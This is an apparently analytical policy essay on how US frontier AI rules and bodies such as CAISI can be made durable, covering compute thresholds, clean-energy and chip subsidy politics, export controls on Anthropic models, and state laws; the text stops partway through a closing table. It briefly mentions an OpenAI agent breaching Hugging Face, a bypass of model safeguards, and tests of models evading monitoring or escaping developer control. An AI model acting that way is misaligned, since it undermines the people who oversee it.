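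Other technical measures also have flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace AI development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan replied with Anthropic data, described in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because the company had improved the later training. Limits on loss alone could push companies to do more later training, which carries its own risks. Kaplan preferred to combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do themselves, with outside evaluators checking the results. Such tests track risk more closely than compute does, but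 developers cannot know the results before training, and companies and regulators may disagree about them.

A law could also pick out companies by rank. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker proposed a bill in December 2026 that would cover the five fastest-moving AI laboratories and limit the share of computing power they devote to AI improving itself. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. A ranking does not go out of date as models become more efficient, but it would miss a dangerous model from the sixth laboratory, and quarterly adjustments give a lot of power to whoever runs the office.

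A statute can also let an agency adjust a threshold in only one direction. Under federal appliance law, the Energy Department can tighten an efficiency standard but not weaken it. In 2001 the Bush administration tried to relax a standard for air conditioners that the Clinton administration had just issued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court blocked the change. An AI law could likewise let an agency lower the compute threshold by rule and leave any increase to Congress, so a hostile agency could keep the threshold where it is but not raise it.

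This kind of ratchet binds agencies but not Congress. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal several recent appliance standards, including one for gas water heaters. A ratchet would also worsen the problem Sacks described, because an agency that lowered the threshold too far could not raise it again. A revenue floor would spare most startups. Each reduction could also lapse after a few years unless the agency renewed it, but a hostile agency could then undo a reduction simply by letting it expire.

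Lowering a compute threshold will not keep it effective forever. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 60-fold, points out that once dangerous models need little enough compute, developers can train them on small clusters that no government monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, no compute threshold would work. The case for giving an agency some discretion therefore rests on more than the need to update the threshold, because at some point the law will need a different way to decide which models it covers.

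## Who defends a program once it exists: clean-energy credits, chip subsidies and CAISI

Careful drafting cannot stop a later Congress from repealing a law, so a program also needs people who will defend it. According to policy feedback theory, the people who benefit from the program should do so. Two laws that Biden signed in August 2022 are a test of this theory. The Inflation Reduction Act subsidized clean energy, mainly through tax credits, and the CHIPS and Science Act subsidized chipmaking and chip research in the United States. In July 2025 Republicans repealed or cut many of the clean-energy credits. The chip subsidies stayed in law, but the Trump administration changed what the government got in return for them.

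### The clean-energy credits

No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. Its supporters hoped that new factories would make Republicans reluctant to repeal it, and most of the announced investment was in Republican districts. E2, a group of business leaders who favor clean energy, counted 334 large projects that companies announced in the law's first two years. Republican districts had nearly 60% of the projects, 68% of the expected jobs and 85% of the investment, according to Floodlight's *GOP gets 85% of the benefit of climate law*. These were plans, and about a third of the announcements gave no figure for money or jobs. Using other data, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) puts the Republican districts' share at just over three-quarters of $421 billion.

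At first the strategy seemed to work. In March 2024 the House rejected, by 323 to 99, an amendment that would have hurt companies using the law's subsidies. More than 100 Republicans voted against the amendment (Brugger 2024, *Why House Republicans voted in the climate law's favor*). That August, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits. In January 2025 Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 Republicans who might oppose a large-scale repeal, based on the investment in their districts, how competitive their seats were and their environmental voting records. The Republican majority was so small that a few of these members could have blocked a repeal, but Mihan and Fankhauser warned that party leaders might change the members' minds.

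In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the clean-energy credits, and 14 of them repeated their support in May. A week later the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that cut the credits, so a single switched vote would have defeated it. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it.

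The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy* (2025) reports that all 21 voted for the final version on 3 July. One of them, Don Bacon of Nebraska, said he had to weigh the whole bill and wanted to make lower income tax rates permanent. Only two Republicans voted against it. One was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who was among the 32 in the forecast. Its data showed no clean-energy investment in his district, but he had the strongest environmental voting record of any House Republican.

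Because the credits were part of the tax code, Republicans could cut them through budget reconciliation. Gallucci's *Geothermal survives in 'big, beautiful' budget bill* and the National Law Review describe how the law treated some technologies very differently from others.

| Credit | After the July 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Clean energy in homes | Ended after 2025 |
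| Vehicle chargers | Ended on 30 June 2026 |
| New wind and solar plants | Only if construction began by mid-2026 or the plant operates before the end of 2027 |
| New geothermal, nuclear, hydropower and battery storage | Full credit if construction begins by 2033, falling to zero in 2036 |
| Existing nuclear plants, biofuels and carbon capture | Kept |

The credits that survived had defenders inside the Republican coalition. Geothermal companies drill with the same equipment and workers as oil and gas companies and share some of their investors. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former head of a fracking company that invested in a geothermal startup, helped protect geothermal during the negotiations. He also pressed Congress to keep support for nuclear power, which the administration wanted partly for its AI plans. House Republicans called him into a meeting the night before their vote, and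 the Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear* reports that he helped them work out new wording. House leaders had already kept the biofuel credits to satisfy some objectors.

Carbon capture did better still, since Congress raised the credit for some projects, according to *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) by C2ES, a climate policy think tank. The remaining credits matter because, Hart argues in *A Year Later, Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill Act*, helping immature technologies such as advanced geothermal power get cheaper could cut global emissions more than the lost wind and solar credits would have.

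### Why the investment gave so little protection

Voters may not connect a new factory with the law that helped pay for it. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new clean-energy projects. Those living nearest were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than those in the same state living farthest away. They were no more likely to credit the Biden administration, and the data rule out an effect larger than about seven points. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* reports that, overall, 49% of people thought their governor was at least partly responsible for the new projects and 41% thought Biden was.

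The researchers also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Companies usually thanked governors and local officials, probably because they have to work with both parties for years. In Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian says more speeches by Biden might have backfired by turning local projects into partisan ones. He thinks unions and civic groups could have explained the federal role more credibly, but says there was little local organizing around the tax credits.

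Two studies of the 2024 election found no reward for Democrats from new clean-energy factories. Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, whose work appears in the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, compared voters in counties that received factories with voters in similar counties that did not, and found no measurable gain for Kamala Harris. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) made a similar comparison and found no consistent reward or punishment in presidential, congressional or governors' races.

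Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, which were supposed to create 1,700 and 5,000 jobs. Local leaders valued the jobs but mostly credited state money. Some did not expect a repeal to affect them, since their project's funding was already in place. Union leaders in the building trades understood the federal role, but few union members lived nearby and many of the plants' future workers had not yet been hired, while opponents already lived there. In a 2024 local primary in Michigan, three challengers who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant won easily. Ford announced in December 2025 that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers in Kentucky.

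More time might have helped, because factories that have run for years have workers who could lose their jobs. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt it, since states had been trying to attract companies to both sites long before the law passed.

Voters' indifference explains why members felt safe cutting the credits, but party discipline better explains why the companies' lobbying failed. David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas, studied 38 House Republicans who demanded full repeal in May 2025. Only ten had projects under the law in their districts, and 28 came from strongly Republican districts, where a primary challenger is a greater threat than a Democrat. Local investment therefore seems to have affected which Republicans asked to keep the credits, but to have changed hardly any of their votes on a bill that carried most of the president's agenda.

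Members of Congress are freer to follow local interests on a narrower vote. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* examined a 2023 House vote on whether to allow new solar tariffs, which would help American panel makers. Twelve Democrats broke with Biden to support the tariffs. Representatives were more than twice as likely to vote for the tariffs for each solar factory in their district. The vote covered only the tariffs, and the solar industry was divided over them.

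### The chip subsidies

Republicans helped write the CHIPS Act. Todd Young, the Indiana senator who now sponsors a bill to codify CAISI, drafted its foundation. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to repeal the act, but it left the subsidies in place. Nordhaus argues in *After the Green Vortex* that Republicans protected laws they had helped pass, regardless of how much their districts benefited. That fits the votes, but chips also matter to the military and to competition with China, which would have given Republicans a reason to keep the subsidies even if they had not helped write the act.

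The administration instead converted the program without any change to the statute. A March 2025 executive order moved the office that ran the manufacturing subsidies into a new Investment Accelerator, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2025). In August the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares in Intel, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). It paid with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Manufacturing Dive reports that $5.7 billion of this came from CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate program.

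The practice has spread across several industries, and Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 government deals with companies. In July 2026 the Commerce Department offered seven chip companies a combined $874 million, each in return for a minority stake. Young had objected that Congress never meant the law to give the government a major stake in Intel (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Supporters can answer that taxpayers deserve a share of the profits.

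Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has done more than Congress to challenge the government's 10% stake in the company. He is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department. Filings in the case suggest that officials told Intel the stake was not negotiable (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December (Stan, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, 2026).

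The research money had a different outcome. The CHIPS Act required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a partnership between government and industry, and Biden's officials arranged for a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, the department signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast worth up to $7.4 billion. It required payments every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it limited the government's right to cancel.

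In August Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared the agreement void. Lutnick (2025), in *Natcast CEO Letter*, cited a law that bars agencies from setting up corporations to act as agencies without specific authorization from Congress. He also objected that the agreement was an attempt to tie "future administrations' hands". The Justice Department supported him in a formal opinion, but admitted that it had informally told Biden's officials the plan was legal. The Commerce Department announced that NIST would take over the center immediately.

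*Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Natcast laid off most of its staff and that the government canceled funding for three planned research facilities. NIST now offers the money through an open competition and encourages applicants to propose a financial return for taxpayers. Former officials told Zhang that the new plan favored quick results over the lasting research institution that Natcast's founders wanted. The statute preserved the center and its funding, but not the operator or its plans. Protecting AI testing by moving it to an outside nonprofit would therefore require Congress to authorize that nonprofit by name, or at least in clear terms.

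### Who would defend an AI testing body

CAISI gives companies no tax credits and builds no factories, so its defenders need other reasons to support it. The table lists the likely interests of seven groups and when each might withdraw its support.

| Group | What it gains | When its interest would turn |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | One main contact in government and outside evidence that their models are safe | When tests delay a release or results lead to regulation |
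| Auditors | Official methods to follow, and paid work if a law requires audits | When the government does the same tests for free |
| Security agencies | Knowledge of how models could help attackers | When they can run the tests themselves or want the results kept secret |
| Universities | Research partnerships and test sites | When the body competes with research grants for money |
| Members of Congress | Technical advice, and a response to offer voters after an incident | When party leaders oppose it |
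| State officials | Expertise that few states can afford | When Congress combines it with preemption of state AI laws |
| The concerned public | Lower risk | When attention fades or the body seems to serve companies |

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress in a letter to write the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, into law by the end of that year, but Congress did not. When staff cuts at NIST threatened the institute in February 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology defended it on grounds of competitiveness. That argument appealed to the administration's goals, but Lutnick also had his own uses for the testers, so it is hard to say how much such protests helped the institute survive.

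A year later, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, endorsed Young's bill to authorize CAISI. So did a technology think tank and two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). The trade group wanted to promote American AI abroad, whereas the Alliance for Secure AI wanted Congress to follow the bill with a law on AI's effects on workers and families. Both can support a center that only runs voluntary tests of models and writes standards, but they would probably disagree if Congress gave the center power over companies.

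Some of the same companies' leaders and investors are spending heavily against regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes strict state AI laws and wants a single national framework. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. A voluntary testing center is compatible with Leading the Future's aims, so a company can support CAISI while its leaders fund candidates who oppose binding rules.

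Auditors are too few to be much of a political force. Groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, usually need a developer's permission to test its advanced models. Security agencies have more influence, but they use it inside the government rather than lobbying in public. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force on national security testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. Those departments could defend CAISI's budget, or argue that they should do the work themselves. Universities would lose some research partnerships if the center closed, but they would lose far more if Congress cut the National Science Foundation. The same annual spending bill funds the foundation and NIST, so universities might not fight for a larger CAISI at the expense of their grants.

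Supporters of AI safety in Congress organized on 19 November 2026, when Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to propose and endorse safety bills, brief members quickly after AI incidents and connect their offices with outside experts (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans.

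That is fewer than the 21 Republicans who signed the clean-energy letter and then voted for the cuts. One founding member, Celeste Maloy of Utah, voted for the July 2025 law although her district had about $6.3 billion in clean-energy investment in Mihan and Fankhauser's data. But AI safety is not yet as partisan as climate policy, and a vote on CAISI alone would resemble the solar tariff vote more than the tax bill. The caucus would face a harder choice if party leaders put a cut to CAISI into a large spending bill.

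State officials have shown that they can win such a fight. The House version of the same 2025 tax bill would have barred states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. These officials were defending their own powers, and many belonged to the governing party, as Wright did when he defended nuclear power. They would have less reason to fight for CAISI, and some would oppose a CAISI bill that also overrode state laws.

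The public is worried about AI but has not organized to defend any particular agency. In polling before the 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters called AI a major issue, and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. Few of those voters are likely to know that CAISI exists.

### Prevented harm and organized beneficiaries

A testing body succeeds by preventing accidents, and nobody can point to a prevented accident. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. The value of an AI testing body is even harder to show than that of a levee, because past floods give some idea of what a levee prevents.

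Incidents can make the benefits easier to see. Whitesides' office justified the new caucus by citing an OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. But interest tends to fade after an incident, and budgets come up every year.

Congress could instead give a body duties that create an organized group of users. Requiring disclosure is the cheapest way to do this. Since the 1980s, factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database. When the Environmental Protection Agency loosened the reporting rules in 2006, a dozen states sued, and in 2009 Congress restored the old rules. State officials, journalists and residents had been using the data and noticed what they would lose. If CAISI had to publish its test results, insurers, researchers and companies buying AI systems might come to rely on them too.

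User fees could make AI companies want a well-staffed agency. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and fees now provide nearly half of the agency's budget. The fee program expires every five years, and the industry lobbies to renew it because a lapse would slow approvals. The law also stops the FDA from collecting the fees if Congress cuts the agency's public funding too far, so legislators cannot simply replace public money with company money. If ten developers evenly split the $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs, each would pay $10 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

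Developers would have a reason to pay CAISI only if they needed something from it, such as a required test or protection from state rules. They can release a model without CAISI's approval, whereas a drug company cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's. Congress can also cut funding that comes from outside the annual spending bills. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, and the July 2025 law cut the maximum it can draw by nearly half.

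Required audits give the auditors a business to protect. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made auditors check large companies' financial controls. It also created a board to oversee the auditors, funded by fees on public companies and brokers. Businesses complained about the cost, but large companies still have to get the audits more than 20 years later. In 2025 the House voted to move the board's work into the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), again as part of the tax bill. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that reconciliation could not be used for this. Its chair left that summer at the request of the SEC's chairman. The House had not tried to end the audits, which suggests that an industry may defend its own work more firmly than the body that supervises it.

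### When the tested firms are the main defenders

A body that depends on AI developers for political support, money or access to models may start to serve their interests. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without corruption, because officials who deal mostly with companies may come to share their view of what is reasonable.

The FDA offers some evidence. It agreed to review deadlines in return for the fees. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Faster approvals also help patients, and slow reviews were one reason Congress introduced the fees.

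A shortage of expertise can have a similar effect. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX because the agency could not check everything itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found serious weaknesses in that arrangement. CAISI is more exposed to this problem than the aviation agency was, since most of the people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. It also relies on voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. Obernolte's bill would bar regulators from using what companies share, which would encourage companies to be open but also means a worrying result might have no consequences.

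Industry support still has advantages. A small office without it might get no models to test and have few allies when Congress sets its budget. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access, yet developers' own reports list weaknesses it found. The clearest interference with CAISI's findings so far came from administration officials, who told it to pause its public reports in 2026. Strong support from companies might help a center resist such pressure, although the companies would have little reason to object if the unpublished results were about their own models.

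Congress could let companies pay for testing without letting them choose or reward their testers. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

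The same design would be harder to use for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a few companies build the most capable models and few outside groups can test them. An auditor assigned at random would probably have worked for the developer before or hope to work for it later. Rechecking would be the easiest part to copy, if CAISI had enough staff and computing power to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

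## How fast each route has moved on frontier AI since 2025

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced AI models, but state legislatures and the White House have acted. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. That same month two members of Congress published a detailed draft of a federal law but had not introduced it by early December.

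### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials disagreed about how to respond. Axios reported a draft order on 20 May, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions timeline. Trump postponed that draft, then signed a revised version on 2 June (Burg and Worcester 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The final order asked for 30 days of early access to new models, down from a reported 90 in the draft.

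*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs the National Security Agency to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security had 60 days to design this voluntary framework, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing.

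The White House could move quickly partly because the order compels no company to do anything. The order cites no specific statute, and Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that mandatory licensing would have needed one. The order also brought no new money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it created a clearinghouse for software flaws under the Treasury, which had not specifically requested funds for it. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked 16 months before this one.

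The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models (those anyone can download), including the leading Chinese ones.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

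On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards.

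Lutnick eased the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a 26 June letter that let approved organizations use Mythos 5. A third letter on 30 June lifted the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

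According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the first letter relied on two existing powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a single company that it needs a license because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Such a letter can be confidential and needs no public notice. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

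It is doubtful that these powers covered the case. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military intelligence regulation applies only to a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. Also, a person who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer, not the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department control remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

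The department's best reply is that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. But its rules treat finished software differently from source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the software. Biden's chip export rule, since withdrawn, would have created a control category for model weights, but it would not have settled whether using a model remotely counts as receiving it.

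In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the department on 18 June to identify every statute and rule it relied on for the controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may let the government argue that the case is moot, as it successfully did over the methane deadlines.

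### Why critics call it a licensing system

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request carried a threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

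A normal licensing system has published criteria, a procedure for applying and a way to appeal. In June the companies needed the government's approval but had none of these. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or favor a company in which he had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It calls the system licensing on the basis of two cases a few weeks apart and the secret framework that followed.

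A later president could revoke the order in a day, and a later commerce secretary could end any remaining controls by letter. Agencies could drop the framework without telling anyone. But the 2018 export act would remain, so a new administration could also send letters like the one to Anthropic. Unless a court or Congress rules out that use of the act, the power to withdraw a model may outlast the voluntary system built around it.

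### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their discussion draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Mythos's hacking abilities motivated Trahan to join him. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the two wrote that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it.

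Besides the reporting duties, the draft would set up a system of licensed auditors, protect whistleblowers, and give CAISI a basis in statute and up to $100 million a year. It would also renew the 2015 information-sharing law and includes a section on the shared computing resource for researchers. In return for the federal rules, states could not enforce their own laws on AI model development for three years.

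The auditors would check whether a developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan is adequate. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control. Under the draft, a plan is adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to speed up medical research could use that test to justify a considerable risk, and an auditor would have trouble proving the developer wrong.

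The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act stalled for several reasons. Its sponsors published it to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) from Rep. Obernolte's office, and the comments included objections from opposing sides. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes resistance from industry, civil society and labor. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

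The White House also offered to back online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress overrode state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Free speech groups objected to the deal. The election campaign then took up the autumn. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

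### Rival proposals and the defense bill

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main proposals on frontier models differ in who would control the developers and what would happen to state laws.

| Proposal | Main idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
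| Great American AI Act | Audits, incident reports and a three-year override of state laws | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Rules on frontier risks and on restricting models | Introduced, not law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to control remote use of restricted technology | Introduced, not law |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Senator Marsha Blackburn's national AI framework | Not law |
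| OpenAI's framework | Copy state laws into federal law, then override the states | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let the government block a model after proving danger in court | Company proposal, under revision |

OpenAI published its framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it as "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt the rules that California, New York and Illinois had already written. This would give companies one set of rules they already knew how to follow.

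Politico published Anthropic's bill in October after the company circulated it privately in Congress. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Auditors would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

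The court requirement would prevent another letter like the one Lutnick sent. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. But the word "imminent" sets a high bar. Officials might have strong evidence that a model could help build a weapon but no evidence that anyone was about to use it that way.

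The annual defense authorization act remains the most likely way for Congress to pass AI legislation. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through this act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 act by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Negotiators were still receiving requests about the final text in November.

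Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense act (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Any proposal left out of that act and other year-end bills will have to start again in January 2027.

### California and New York

California's law grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener proposed in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to submit to outside audits, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

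Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and added its main transparency rules in July, after the experts reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not include the shutdown requirement or the audits.

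In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and both houses passed it in June. Their version would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law by dropping that ban and lowering the fines. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, just over a year after the signing.

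New York went further than California by creating a dedicated oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and must publish yearly reports. Large developers have to register with it and pay assessments that cover its costs. The department already charges banks and insurers this way. The office will therefore not compete with schools and hospitals for tax revenue, whereas CAISI's budget depends on Congress every year. But New York's governor chooses the head of the department, so a governor who disliked the law could leave the office with few staff and little to do.

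Both laws also made enemies. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

### Threats to the state laws

On 11 December 2025, days after congressional negotiators left a provision overriding state AI laws out of the defense act, Trump signed an executive order targeting those laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said the act "wasn't the best place" for overriding them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The order told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, asked the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the June 2026 order as building on it.

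A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and no federal statute yet regulates frontier models. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farms across the country. Free speech may be a better argument. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers describe their training data, arguing in part that the law forces companies to speak. The same argument could apply to SB 53, which makes companies publish safety plans.

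Cutting off the broadband money would also raise a legal problem, since Congress sets the conditions on federal grants. The order may still discourage some legislators, but Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month the order was issued. A new president could revoke the order and disband the task force.

Congress is a greater threat, because a federal statute can override state laws at once and only Congress can reverse it. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act in early 2027, states would be unable to enforce their laws on model development until early 2030. If a president who opposed the federal rules took office in January 2029 and stopped enforcing them, developers would face neither federal nor state enforcement for about a year, unless the act let states enforce the federal rules. Congress could avoid this gap by making the override end whenever the federal government stopped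 enforcing those rules.

### How long each measure took

The table shows the time from each measure's first public version to the day it took effect. It includes the 2020 act that created the National AI Initiative as an example of how long a successful federal AI statute can take.

| Measure | Days from proposal to effect | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | 0, with no public proposal | Commerce secretary | A new letter, which came after 18 days |
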